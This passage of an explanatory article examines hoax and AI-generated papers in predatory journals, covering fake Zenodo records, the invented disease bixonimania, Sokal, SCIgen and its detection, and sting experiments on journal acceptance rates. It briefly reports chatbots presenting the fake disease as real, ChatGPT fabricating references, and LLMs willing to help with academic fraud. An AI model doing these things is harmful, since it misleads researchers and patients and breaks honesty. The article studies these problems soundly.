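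The timestamps are strong evidence of backdating, but the evidence that the authors were invented is weaker. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, although the researchers had not searched for her. However, they had chosen the journals because of their links to names like hers. She appears on 77 records, less than 5% of the total, and none of the other frequent names was a favourite in the tests. The researchers inferred that the remaining authors were invented too, mainly because the journals and dates were false. They acknowledge that some of these names may belong to real researchers.

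They also describe the academic record as "quietly haunted", a stronger claim than their Zenodo results support. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar, another free index, contained none of the 1,655 records. Diago's paper was in OpenAlex by early February, less than three months after publication. The comparison is loose, because the two indexes work differently and most of the Zenodo records were only weeks old. But Semantic Scholar did include two papers by "Elara Voss", a name that OpenAI's models often generate, and one had appeared in a journal on Beall's List. Publishing in a predatory journal may still be a more reliable way to get a paper indexed than a mass upload.

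Invented names have also spread on ResearchGate, a networking site for academics. Brzozowski and Chung counted pages there that combined surnames from names the models often generate, and pages that combined ordinary surnames. The number of pages with ordinary combinations stayed between 2 and 11 a month, while the number with suspicious ones rose to 62 in April 2026. One ResearchGate profile lists 35 papers on subjects from oil refineries to farming, some with Elena Vasquez as co-author. The site had verified the profile through a university email address, which Pascual Chiago could also have supplied.

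Brzozowski told Maiberg that AI-generated pages containing these names are already entering the training data of other models, so the names may soon stop being useful for detecting which model wrote a text.

### Whether chatbots repeat fake research

Diago's paper is unlikely to mislead a patient, since someone would need to have heard of Gyneco-Obstetric Algebraic Didactics before asking a chatbot about it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tried a fake closer to what patients ask about. In early 2024, her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which too much screen time supposedly turned people's eyelids pink, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints.

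The preprints were as obviously false as Diago's paper. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the text stated that the whole paper was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "intriguing and relatively rare" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

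Some of these answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, which makes a chatbot more likely to go wrong. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They reached bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens and blue light. A viral thread later claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The newsletter aicentral pointed out that this figure is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives in a day.

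Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how text from the web ends up in a model's training data. But companies usually take months to train and release a model, and the answers appeared soon after the preprints, so at least some of the chatbots probably found the texts by searching the web. Mistakes found that way are easier to correct, because a search no longer finds a page once it is taken down, while a model may retain what it learned in training. Civinini gives the example of "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that arose partly when software misread two papers from the 1950s by joining words from separate columns. Researchers have since found it embedded in AI models.

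Human researchers also repeated the fake. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal that later retracted their paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the disease look more credible to chatbots.

A retraction helps only if the AI tool takes it into account. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three models on 161 high-profile articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. The best model identified 29 as retracted and the worst identified 19. The models' answers often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the title and abstract, which suggests that the models based their answers on the text they were given. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes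 a test of 21 chatbots on a list of 132 publications. The chatbots were also unreliable, and their results changed when the researchers repeated the same prompts.

AI research tools cite fewer retracted papers when they can check a paper's status. In a 2025 test by MIT Technology Review, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the research tool Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers without noting the retractions. After the company added retraction data from several sources, Consensus cited five of the retracted papers. Elicit also cited five, and its developer told the magazine that the tool removes papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted. The *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* could probably get Chiago's paper removed from Elicit by retracting it, but in March 2026 the journal was still asking him to pay for it.

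## Earlier hoax papers and what ChatGPT changed

Academics were submitting nonsense papers to journals long before chatbots could write them. A single hoax, like a medical case report on one patient, can show that something happens but not how often. The earlier hoaxes are still worth comparing with Diago's because their authors chose different kinds of venue, and some learned more about how those venues worked internally.

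### Sokal and *Social Text*

In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published "Transgressing the Boundaries: Toward a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity" in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies. According to Physics Today's *Commentators reexamine physicist Alan Sokal's purposeful 1996 parody paper*, he claimed that quantum gravity undermined the concept of existence and made way for an "emancipatory mathematics". A couple of weeks later he announced in the magazine *Lingua Franca* that he believed none of it. He wanted to expose what he saw as sloppy, relativist thinking in parts of the humanities.

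In that announcement, *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal called the hoax an "admittedly uncontrolled" experiment to test whether a leading journal would print nonsense that sounded good and flattered its editors' ideological preconceptions. *Social Text* printed it, but Sokal had not sent anyone an equally bad article with the opposite politics, so nobody can tell how much the flattery mattered. His job may have mattered too. In a letter to Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller wondered whether the editors had been so eager to claim a physicist as one of their own that they published something they thought "hokey".

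The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel, who also wrote to the magazine, picked out a passage in which Sokal compared "pro-choice" feminists with mathematicians who accept the axiom of choice. The axiom is that, for any collection of sets that don't overlap, some set contains exactly one member of each. It has nothing to do with abortion, but a reader needs a little mathematics to get the joke. Steven Fuller, a sociologist with an article in the same issue, admitted that he had missed the hoax at first and had taken Sokal for a physicist who didn't know the history of his own field.

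The editors wrote in Times Higher Education that they regretted publishing the article, but that journals of opinion like theirs were not peer-reviewed and depended on authors' good faith. Sokal had therefore tested editors' judgement outside their own subject, not peer review.

The literary scholar Stanley Fish defended the editors who published Sokal's hoax, arguing that researchers have to take their colleagues' reports on trust. Boghossian and Nagel accepted this for experiments, since a reviewer usually cannot check whether one took place. But Sokal had reported no experiment, and anyone could judge his arguments by reading them. Fish's defence fits Diago's journal slightly better, because his paper did report experiments. A trusting reviewer could have believed that the 60 pregnant women existed, but would still have had reason to question the claim that the Fibonacci sequence made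 people crave prime numbers.

When Sokal announced his hoax, he called the journal a leading one. He later wrote that the paper's publication proved only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty.

### A program that writes papers

In 2005 three graduate students at MIT, Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, spent a week or two writing SCIgen, a program that generates random computer-science papers with graphs, figures and citations. Their motive was much like Diago's. In MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, Stribling recalls that they wanted "to get back at these people who were spamming us".

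SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace placeholders with phrases. A phrase can contain more placeholders, and the program keeps replacing them until only ordinary words are left. Three rules are enough for a toy version:

- SENTENCE → We show that THING and THING are CLAIM.
- THING → compilers | hash tables | neural networks | web browsers
- CLAIM → equivalent | incompatible | impossible to simulate

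The program chooses at random from the options separated by bars. It might produce "We show that compilers and web browsers are equivalent." All 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 possible sentences are grammatical.

"Context-free" means that a rule applies the same way whatever words surround the placeholder. The toy program therefore has no way to avoid repeating a choice, and 12 of its 48 sentences compare something with itself, as in "We show that hash tables and hash tables are incompatible." SCIgen has far more rules, but they work the same way. *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, by Labbé, Labbé and Portet, gives "The SCI_ACT is a SCI_ADJ SCI_PROBLEM" as one of its sentence frames. The students wrote the frames by hand, which is why each sentence reads like competent English though the paper as a whole means nothing.

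The students submitted two SCIgen papers to the World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics (WMSCI), which Krohn described as "spammy". The organisers accepted *Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy* as a "non-reviewed" paper, so they did not claim that anyone had reviewed it. They rejected the other paper, and the students say only that this happened "for some reason" on the project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*. One acceptance out of two doesn't show that the conference accepted everything. When the hoax came out, the organisers withdrew the students' invitation. The students raised $2,401.43 from 165 donors in 72 hours, travelled to Orlando anyway and gave three randomly generated talks in the conference hotel. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest professional body in the field, stopped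 sponsoring the event.

In 2009, a SCIgen hoax tested a journal's claim of peer review. Philip Davis, then a graduate student at Cornell, and Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, sent a SCIgen paper to *The Open Information Science Journal*, published by Bentham Science. They gave their employer as the Center for Research in Applied Phrenology, whose initials spell CRAP. The journal told them the paper had passed peer review and asked for $800, and Davis then withdrew it. Earlier that year, another Bentham journal had reviewed and rejected a SCIgen paper from him. On the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, he concluded only that Bentham applied peer review inconsistently.

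### One sentence, 863 times

The hoax paper *Get me off Your Fucking Mailing List*, by the computer scientists Mazières and Kohler, repeats the sentence in its title over and over. It is laid out like a real article, with an abstract and university affiliations. In 2014 Peter Vamplew, an Australian computer scientist, sent it to the *International Journal of Advanced Computer Technology*, hoping the journal would stop emailing him. The sentence is repeated 863 times, according to TimesLIVE's *Get me off your f**king mailing list paper accepted by 'journal'* (2014). That comes to about 6,000 words, a normal length for a paper.

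The International Journal of Advanced Computer Technology offered to publish the paper for $150. TimesLIVE also reported that the paper had already appeared, but the acceptance is better documented because the journal's review form survives. On that form, the paper scored "Excellent" for accuracy and appropriateness to the journal, and "Very Good" for innovation and as "introductory study material for revolutionary new concepts".

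Any reviewer who read a single line of this paper would have known it wasn't research. The form therefore shows that a journal can give marks in each category to a paper nobody has looked at. Diago's marks of "Good" and "Fair" deserve no more weight than these, even if someone did open his file.

### Push-scooters and hydroxychloroquine

A 2020 hoax is the clearest example of how a journal can overrule its own reviewers and editors. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, advocates of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, including a member of the French parliament, published a study in the *Asian Journal of Medicine and Health* that credited the drug with speeding patients' recovery. Florian Cova, one of the hoaxers, told Retraction Watch that the drug's supporters had called the journal "as serious as the Lancet". He and Mathieu Rebeaud, a graduate student, set out to show that the journal would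 accept anything for money.

One earlier hoax paper was about whether hydroxychloroquine prevents push-scooter accidents. Some of its authors are imaginary, and one is the French president's dog. In one experiment, participants rode down a 45° slope towards a brick wall and braked at the last moment, according to an extract in the MetaFilter post *It is urgent to prescribe hydroxychloroquine for push-scooters users* (2020). The authors left out another study because it had not given "the results we wanted".

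The journal posted its review files after the hoax came out, and Science Integrity Digest's *Journal accepts fake story about scooters and hydroxychloroquine* (2020) describes them. The first reviewer asked for more detail on methods, a larger sample and a smaller font. The second reasonably pointed out that accidents might have fallen because fewer people were riding scooters, and seems to have been satisfied when the authors added this. The third hardly commented at all. None of the three realised the paper was a joke, but two editors recommended rejection, and one of them wrote "Please reject the manuscript!" The journal replaced that editor with one who had no objection, and the other editor who had recommended rejection then switched to supporting publication.

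This journal did obtain reviews, and at least one of its editors recognised that the paper was worthless, but it accepted the paper anyway. That suggests a business decision more than carelessness, and a stricter reviewer would probably have made no difference.

The journal retracted the paper within 24 hours of publication, citing "serious scientific fraud", after the authors had revealed the hoax on Twitter. Rebeaud agreed that it deserved to be withdrawn but said that it should never have been published. The hoax showed that publication in the journal was no evidence that the earlier hydroxychloroquine study was right, though it did not show that the study was wrong. Researchers such as the epidemiologist Dominique Costagliola had challenged the study itself, finding errors in its analysis and noting that only some of the patients had been tested for Covid.

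The publisher, ScienceDomain International, had previously caught two well-known stings and boasted that this cleared it of being predatory. Its record shows that a single rejection is limited evidence about a publisher, and the SCIgen rejections show the same about a single acceptance.

### What each hoax could test

| Hoax | What the venue did | Who could have spotted the nonsense |
|---|---|---|
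| Sokal, 1996 | Editors decided without outside review | Someone with some mathematics or physics |
| SCIgen at WMSCI, 2005 | Accepted it as "non-reviewed" | A computer scientist |
| SCIgen at Bentham, 2009 | Told the authors it had passed peer review | A computer scientist |
| Mailing list, 2014 | Filled in a review form | Anyone who could read |
| Push-scooters, 2020 | Used three reviewers and three editors | Anyone who read the methods |
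| Diago, 2025 | Sent marks and suggestions | Anyone who read the abstract |

A hoax on a respected journal can change people's minds because they expected the journal to catch it. Other scholars took *Social Text* seriously, so its mistake started an argument about standards in a whole field, even though one article was thin evidence about the field. The "grievance studies" hoaxes of 2017–2018 later revived that argument. People already expect a suspected predatory journal to accept a hoax paper, and a reader of Diago's account on Retraction Watch commented that a rejection would have been the real news.

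The value of such a hoax depends on its audience. Few researchers needed to be told that the *Asian Journal of Medicine and Health* had low standards, but people who had heard it compared with *The Lancet* did. As far as anyone has reported, nobody held the journal that accepted Diago's paper in similar regard. The emails from his hoax are more useful than the fact that the paper was accepted.

### How SCIgen papers give themselves away

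SCIgen's authors meant it as a joke, but other people used it to pad their publication records. In 2014, long before ChatGPT, the publishers IEEE and Springer withdrew more than 120 SCIgen papers. Labbé and colleagues point out that these had supposedly gone through peer review under committees that included senior academics. Computer-generated papers also gave an invented researcher, Ike Antkare, enough citations to rank among the world's most cited scientists.

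Software can recognise these papers because SCIgen draws on a fixed stock of phrases. Labbé and colleagues counted about 1,540 different words in every 10,000 words of SCIgen text, compared with about 2,180 in real computer-science papers. SCIgen's sentences also averaged 13.7 words, compared with 17.3 in real papers, and were more uniform in length.

Their main test measures how far apart two texts are in vocabulary. For texts A and B of equal length, the distance is

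D = Σ |F_A − F_B| / (N_A + N_B)

where F_A and F_B are the number of times a given word occurs in each text, the sum runs over every word in either text, and N_A and N_B are the lengths of the texts. A distance of 0 means the same words in the same proportions, and 1 means no words in common. SCIgen papers were on average 0.62 away from real ones, but lay close to each other, as if one author kept writing the same paper. To test a suspicious text, Labbé (2024), in *SciDetect*, finds the distance to the nearest known SCIgen paper and flags the text if that distance falls below a threshold. He puts the risk of error below 1 in 100,000.

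In the first systematic search, reported in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, Cabanac and Labbé (2021) identified 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. They estimated a prevalence of 75 per million papers in information and computing sciences, or about one in 13,000. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of the 243 and silently removed 34. They were still distributing the other 197, and sometimes selling them, without a warning. Some of the papers included genuine references among the generated ones, evidently added to raise citation counts.

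Labbé and colleagues also tried their test on text from a simpler statistical model trained on President Obama's State of the Union addresses. The model generated each word based on which words had followed the preceding ones in the speeches. Its output was gibberish, but the test grouped it with Obama's real speeches because it used his vocabulary. They tried only two such texts, but the reason for the failure is general. A program that learns from human writing also picks up human word frequencies.

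ChatGPT also learns from human writing, but from vastly more of it, and unlike the Obama imitator, it produces text that makes sense. It has no fixed set of sentence frames for a detector to look up. Its text can still contain clues, such as stock phrases or fabricated references, but these vary with the model and the request, and an author can delete them.

### What ChatGPT added to the hoax

A language model builds a text word by word, choosing each word based on everything before it, including the user's request. Diago could therefore ask ChatGPT for an article that fitted the title and abstract he had already sent. SCIgen cannot do this, because it takes only the authors' names and chooses the subject itself, always within computer science. Other programmers adapted it to physics and mathematics, but each new field needed new rules, and a hoaxer who wanted an article about pregnant mathematicians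 would have had to write rules for that subject.

ChatGPT's main contribution was to let Diago write outside his own field without learning anything about it. He spent only minutes on the paper, far less effort than went into Sokal's parody, in which Fuller saw "vast erudition in cultural studies". But ChatGPT was no faster than SCIgen, which produces a paper at the click of a button. SCIgen was already drawing graphs in 2005, although Diago could have his match his paper's theme. AI also made the fake receipt, the one prop that earlier hoaxers had done without.

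None of this seems to have been necessary for acceptance. A journal had already accepted a paper that repeated one sentence 863 times, and a paper with more plausible prose was more likely to be accepted. Diago said of his demonstration that predatory journals lack rigour, "I don't think I needed AI to tell us that."

Diago had asked ChatGPT for a text that was "clearly absurd and entirely fictitious", so the paper's absurdity doesn't show how well AI can write in 2026. Someone who wanted a sober paper with believable results could have asked for one. Other models will also go along with such a request, judging by a headline that Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) included in March: "these LLMs are willing to commit academic fraud".

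### A forecast from 2023

In *Risks of abuse of large language models, like ChatGPT, in scientific publishing*, published less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Kendall and Teixeira da Silva (2023) predicted that ambitious authors would use it to produce "masses" of papers and place them in predatory journals or in indexed ones with poor screening. They also expected it to help paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts and sell authorship of them. A subscription cost $20 a month, so the sale of one paper could pay for years of it, and one person could run a mill. They warned that databases would become "awash" with such text and that science might even collapse. The article was an opinion piece with no original data, and few of its predictions were precise enough to check.

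The prediction was right about the direction, but none of the later finds shows that databases are awash with ChatGPT-written papers. By May 2024, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* was advertising a list of nearly 100 papers with evidence of ChatGPT's authorship, and Haider and colleagues also found such papers on Google Scholar. The backdated records on Zenodo look like the batch production that Kendall and Teixeira da Silva had described.

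The problem has also reached reputable publishers. In Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*, an author says he used ChatGPT to make sure his references were correct. One of them cited an article that Retraction Watch's co-founder never wrote. This looks more like misplaced confidence in ChatGPT than fraud, and the forecast covered such mistakes in less detail.

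Kendall and Teixeira da Silva's most specific prediction was that "smart" predatory publishers might sell a complete package, writing the paper as well as publishing it. Guillaume Cabanac, who had counted the SCIgen papers, had already described a similar practice to Proto (2022), in which dishonest journals used AI-written articles to fake a long publishing history and attract authors. Diago's journal did neither. Diago supplied the paper, which he had ChatGPT write, and he didn't pay the journal.

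## Experiments that sent test papers to many journals

Nobody can work out how often journals accept nonsense by counting the famous hoaxes, because hoaxers rarely write about papers that were rejected. By 2017 such stunts were so common that, according to Retraction Watch's *May the sting be with you* (2017), the site could not cover them all. But even if journals of some kind accepted only one nonsense paper in 20, 200 attempts would still produce about ten successful hoaxes.

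A test-submission experiment avoids this problem. Researchers send prepared manuscripts to many journals and count both acceptances and rejections. They also have to decide how to count the journals that never answer, of which there are usually many. Dividing acceptances by decisions gives the chance that a journal will accept a bad paper if it makes a decision. Dividing acceptances by submissions gives a lower figure, because unanswered submissions count as rejections. In one experiment, the first figure was four times the second.

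### Bohannon's cancer paper

In 2013 John Bohannon, a journalist with a doctorate in biology, sent versions of a flawed cancer paper to 304 open-access journals, each from a different publisher. He wrote one template, in which a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells, and used a computer program to fill in a different molecule, lichen and type of cell for each journal. He also invented the authors and their institutes. He reported the results in *Science* under the title *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*

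The paper looked normal, but its main result was worthless. According to the caption of the central graph, the effect depended on the dose, but the graph showed the same modest effect at every dose. The reason was in the methods section. Bohannon's imaginary researchers had dissolved the molecule in a lot of alcohol, which kills cells, and had given the untreated cells none. A reviewer needed only a little training in biology to see this.

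The journals accepted 157 papers and rejected 98. Of the other 49 journals, 29 seemed to have been abandoned and 20 were still considering the paper when Bohannon finished. Journals therefore accepted 62% of the papers they decided on, or 52% of all submissions. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments pointing out any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway, much as the journal that published the push-scooter paper overruled its own editors.

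Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so his results can't show whether journals that charge authors are more careless than journals that charge libraries, though some readers took them as a verdict on open access. Even within his sample, charging a fee did not guarantee acceptance. *PLOS ONE*, which charges authors, questioned the ethics of the supposed research and then rejected the paper for its scientific quality.

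### How accurate Beall's List was

The experiment was also the first real test of Beall's List. Bohannon had drawn 121 of the publishers from the list, 167 from the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), and 16 that were in both. The DOAJ is supposed to include only journals with some quality control. Among publishers that completed their review, 82% of those on Beall's List accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the DOAJ.

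Philip Davis, who had submitted SCIgen papers to Bentham in 2009, drew attention to the remaining 18% and argued that Beall had wrongly accused nearly one publisher in five on appearances alone. His objection has some merit, since being on the list could ruin an honest publisher's reputation. But Beall had described his publishers as "potential, possible, or probable" predators, and an unsound publisher can still reject a bad paper, as the publisher of the push-scooter paper had done. Some of the 18% will have been honest and others lucky, but one submission to each publisher is not enough to tell which.

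Beall's list also missed many journals that accepted Bohannon's paper. Bohannon tested 137 publishers on the list. Even if all of them had reached a decision, an 82% acceptance rate would account for only 112 of the 157 acceptances, so at least 45 must have come from publishers that Beall had not listed.

A second experiment tested how journals choose their editors. Piotr Sorokowski of the University of Wrocław and three colleagues invented a scholar called Anna O. Szust, whose name contains *oszust*, the Polish word for a fraud. Her CV showed no editing experience and no articles in the main databases. They applied in her name to join the editorial boards of 360 journals and published the results in *Nature* in 2017.

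| Where the researchers found the journals | Journals asked | Appointed Szust |
|---|---|---|
| Beall's List | 120 | 40 (33%) |
| DOAJ | 120 | 8 (7%) |
| Journals with an official impact factor | 120 | 0 |

At least four journals made her editor-in-chief. This is the only large experiment to include a group of established journals, and it found the clearest difference. It measured something narrower than Bohannon's test, though, because a journal can recruit editors carelessly and still review its papers. An applicant for an unpaid post also pays the journal nothing, which may be why two-thirds of the journals on Beall's List did not take her on, while most of the publishers on it that reached a decision about Bohannon's paper accepted it.

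Someone choosing a journal at the time would have done well to avoid the ones on Beall's List. A university that refused to count any paper from a listed journal would usually have been right, but it would have been unfair to some authors.

### ChatGPT papers at 256 journals

Writing a bad paper used to be part of such an experiment, but for *Predatory publication of AI-generated research papers* (2024), Burgiss, Tatum and colleagues at Virginia Tech left most of the writing to ChatGPT. They started from Kscien's List, a successor to Beall's List that contained 1,298 publishers and journals in May 2023. They selected 256 journals in computing, engineering and science, with no more than three from any publisher.

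The researchers sent these journals five papers written mainly with GPT-4. One presented an improved version of bubble sort, a slow sorting method that programming students learn in their first weeks. Another described a system for reminding employees to clock in. The researchers wanted papers that a novice might believe but that anyone with a bachelor's degree in the field would recognise as worthless. The prose rambled, the results were impossibly good, and every reference was fabricated. When asked for five fictitious references, ChatGPT supplied them with a reminder to replace them with real ones before submitting.

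Each submission came from a different invented author with a working email address, so the team could tell what each journal had sent. Of the 256 journals, 115 sent nothing. Another 76 wrote at least once but never gave a decision. The remaining 65 gave a decision, with 55 accepting the paper and 10 rejecting it.

The acceptance rate was 85% of decisions but only 21% of submissions. The gap is wide partly because the invented authors never answered an email. Sixty-one journals had asked for some further step other than payment. Burgiss and colleagues took this as a sign of at least basic peer review, but a journal might equally have wanted a signed form or a different file format. Diago's journal also asked for changes, then accepted the paper although he had made almost none. Some of the 76 undecided journals would probably have accepted the paper if the authors had replied. If all 76 had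 accepted it, the rate would have been 51% of submissions.

Some of the journals that did not respond may no longer have existed. During the six months of the experiment, 38 of the suspect publishers' web addresses changed hands or stopped working. Most commonly they led to an error page, and next most commonly to a gambling site (11 of the 38). Silence from a defunct journal is not a rejection, so the figure of 21% makes the suspect journals look stricter than they are.

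The team reported 55 acceptances, but their breakdown by submission method adds up to 58, with 21 by email and 37 through a website. They do not explain the other three, which would only raise the share of replying journals that accepted from 39% to 41%. They had expected journals that take submissions by email to be worse, but these accepted slightly less often than journals with a submission website, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

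Journals emailed 42 of the authors to ask for payment, in amounts from $30 to $2,599, and some did so before making any decision about the paper. When an author ignored the bill, several publishers cut the price by between 40% and 94%. The publishers that offered the largest discounts were presumably not spending much of the fee on review. Diago's bill of $2,949 was higher than any of these, and he has not said that he was offered a discount.

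One journal, the *Journal of Robotics and Automation Research*, published the bubble sort paper without payment, edits or any contact with the author after the original upload. Burgiss and colleagues acknowledged that this might reflect a commitment to free publishing, but they were uneasy that nobody had asked for the author's consent. Diago's paper, also worthless, was likewise published without payment. Four of the acceptances came from journals that the team connected to OMICS, which a court had ordered years earlier to stop deceiving authors.

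Burgiss and colleagues concluded that the journals behind the ten rejections had review processes of some academic merit. That may be too generous to at least one journal, which rejected its paper for plagiarism. Three other journals had run plagiarism checks and found that only 2–3% of the text matched existing work. Low figures are expected because plagiarism checkers look for copied passages and ChatGPT mostly composes new ones. The journal may therefore have been right to reject the paper but mistaken about the reason. Free online detectors gave the papers an 87–99% chance of being AI-written, but the team did not report how often the same tools misclassify human writing.

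The researchers also used their results to build a scoring guide for authors, which gives a journal penalty points for things like repeated demands for money and steep discounts. They tested it on the same journals they had used to build it. A guide will nearly always look good on the cases it was fitted to, so it needs a trial on new journals, including respectable ones. The team had sent nothing to respectable journals because they did not want to waste honest reviewers' time, so nobody knows how many of those journals would have accepted the bubble sort paper.

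### Undergraduate essays and 800-word papers

Daniel Stockemer, who had helped to devise the Predation Index, ran a similar test with Farah Fakri, a colleague at the University of Ottawa. They published it in 2026 in *PS: Political Science & Politics*, a journal of the American Political Science Association. They picked 144 potentially predatory journals from spam emails, Beall's List and a specialised database. They sent 76 of them undergraduate course essays, mostly written in the early years of a degree. They sent each of the other 68 one of ten short engineering case studies written entirely by ChatGPT. Pędłowski (2026) summarised the experiment in *Revistas predatórias abrem as porteiras para artigos feitos por ChatGPT*, a post on his Brazilian blog about science and politics.

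Of the 76 journals that received an essay, 39 accepted it, one published it immediately, 11 rejected it and 25 made no decision. Counting the immediate publication as an acceptance, the acceptance rate was 78% of decisions (40 of 51) or 53% of submissions (40 of 76). The engineering papers were accepted more often. Of the 68 journals that received one, 46 accepted it, four rejected it and 18 never replied, for an acceptance rate of 92% of decisions (46 of 50) or 68% of submissions (46 of 68).

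The results do not establish that these journals prefer ChatGPT's work to a student's, because Pędłowski does not describe how Stockemer and Fakri decided which journal got which kind of paper. Unless they assigned the papers at random, the two groups of journals may not have been alike. If the engineering papers went mainly to engineering journals and the essays to the remaining journals, the difference may have more to do with the journals than with the texts. The manuscripts also differed in subject, and the ChatGPT papers were only about 800 words long, which left little to object to.

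Even with perfect random assignment, the difference could be due to chance. If journals treated both kinds of manuscript alike, a gap at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time, whichever denominator is used. That result is suggestive but does not meet the 5% threshold that most researchers use. The calculation also assumes that each journal decides independently, but predatory publishers often run many journals from one office, so the number of independent decisions may be smaller.

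The experiment does clearly show that both kinds of manuscript were easily accepted. The essays were written by people, probably honestly, and were adequate for their original purpose, but they contributed nothing new to their fields. The engineering papers had technical inconsistencies and cited works that do not exist. A journal that reviewed its submissions would have had good reasons to reject either kind. AI therefore seems to have changed the effort needed to produce a paper more than it has changed what the journals will accept.

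Two cases come close to Diago's. A journal of clinical and medical images accepted and published an undergraduate essay on the debt crisis in the Global South. This is a worse mismatch than mathematics teaching in an obstetrics journal, because Diago's paper was full of obstetric words. Stockemer and Fakri submitted one of the papers ChatGPT had written and falsely declared that they had not used AI. The journal accepted the paper and told them it had passed the plagiarism test. Asking authors to declare their use of AI will catch only those who admit it, and the plagiarism test didn't help for the same reason as at Virginia Tech.

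### Comparing the rates

The experiments used different papers, fields and lists of journals, so their rates don't measure the same thing. Comparing them mainly shows how much a rate depends on its denominator.

| Experiment | Sent | Accepted | Rejected | No decision | Share of decisions | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohannon, all publishers | 304 | 157 | 98 | 49 | 62% | 52% |
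| Burgiss and colleagues | 256 | 55 | 10 | 191 | 85% | 21% |
| Stockemer and Fakri, essays | 76 | 40 | 11 | 25 | 78% | 53% |
| Stockemer and Fakri, ChatGPT | 68 | 46 | 4 | 18 | 92% | 68% |

Bohannon's overall acceptance rate is lower than the others because more than half of his publishers came from the DOAJ alone. Publishers on Beall's List accepted his paper in 82% of their decisions, about the same rate as in the later tests. The share of all submissions accepted varies far more between tests, from 21% to 68%, and probably depends a lot on how many of the journals were still in business and whether the researchers answered the journals' emails.

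The figures, 82% in 2013 and 85% in the Virginia Tech test, show no sign that these journals have become stricter since ChatGPT appeared. But a moderate change in either direction could easily go unnoticed, because random error alone leaves a range of roughly 74% to 91% around the Virginia Tech figure.

### Two AI papers at *IEEE Access*

None of these experiments shows how a journal with working checks handles a ChatGPT paper, but a report from October 2026 gives some idea. Benjamin Skuse, a journalist writing for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, arranged to submit two AI-made manuscripts to *IEEE Access*, an open-access journal that charges its authors. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* that neither manuscript reached peer review and the journal published neither.

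Skuse made the first paper with the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. He chose optical solitons, pulses of light that keep their shape as they travel, because he knew the subject. The chatbots produced the abstract, methods, graphs and references piece by piece, for a study that nobody had carried out. Jenny Mahoney, an editor at *IEEE Access*, ran the manuscript through two checking tools. One, the STM Integrity Hub, flagged 12 references as fabricated. The other, from Molecular Connections, could not verify 24. The tools ran separately, so many of the same references may be in both counts.

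Skuse also showed the paper to Gaetano Assanto, a soliton researcher at Roma Tre University with whom he had once worked. Assanto thought it looked professional, but he found too many abbreviations in the abstract and doubted some of the physics. Finding fault with the content took the expertise that peer review is supposed to provide, but the software flagged the references as suspicious without checking the physics.

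The second paper was harder to dismiss. Skuse gave a similar topic to FARS, an automated research system from the company Analemma, which proposed a study, ran the computations and wrote up the results. He then put his own name on the paper and deleted the note disclosing that an automated system had done the work. *IEEE Access* requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, so the manuscript broke the journal's rules without that note, but the editors would have had to discover this themselves.

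This time Mahoney found no fabricated references. She told Skuse that her team would reject the paper because it relied so heavily on unreviewed preprints. She also noticed meaningless labels and other oddities in the figures, which the checking tools had missed. Diago's reviewer had made no comment on his graphs.

Mahoney knew about the test in advance and had agreed to it, so the result is much less informative than a blind submission would have been. An editor who knows a manuscript is fake will look harder at its figures than one with 50 others to get through that day. The test shows what *IEEE Access* can catch with advance warning, which doesn't establish what it catches on an ordinary day. The test was not independent either, since the IEEE publishes both the magazine and the journal. Two papers at one journal are also an even smaller sample than the nine that one blogger tried in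 2017.

Journals may not be able to rely on these grounds for rejection for long. Fabricated references exposed the first paper, but the research tools that Tay checked almost never invent any. A preference for preprints is even easier to fix, because an author can tell the system to cite journal articles. 林 points out that nobody has independently verified the computations in the second paper, so the paper may not be wrong. If its results are sound, a journal that rejected it would be enforcing a rule about disclosure and sources rather than detecting nonsense.

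Most of the suspected predatory journals that made a decision on the Virginia Tech and Ottawa engineering papers accepted them, even though the papers contained the same kind of fabricated references as Skuse's first manuscript. By contrast, *IEEE Access* had tools to check references and used them, at least when it knew it was being watched.

### How surprising Diago's acceptance was

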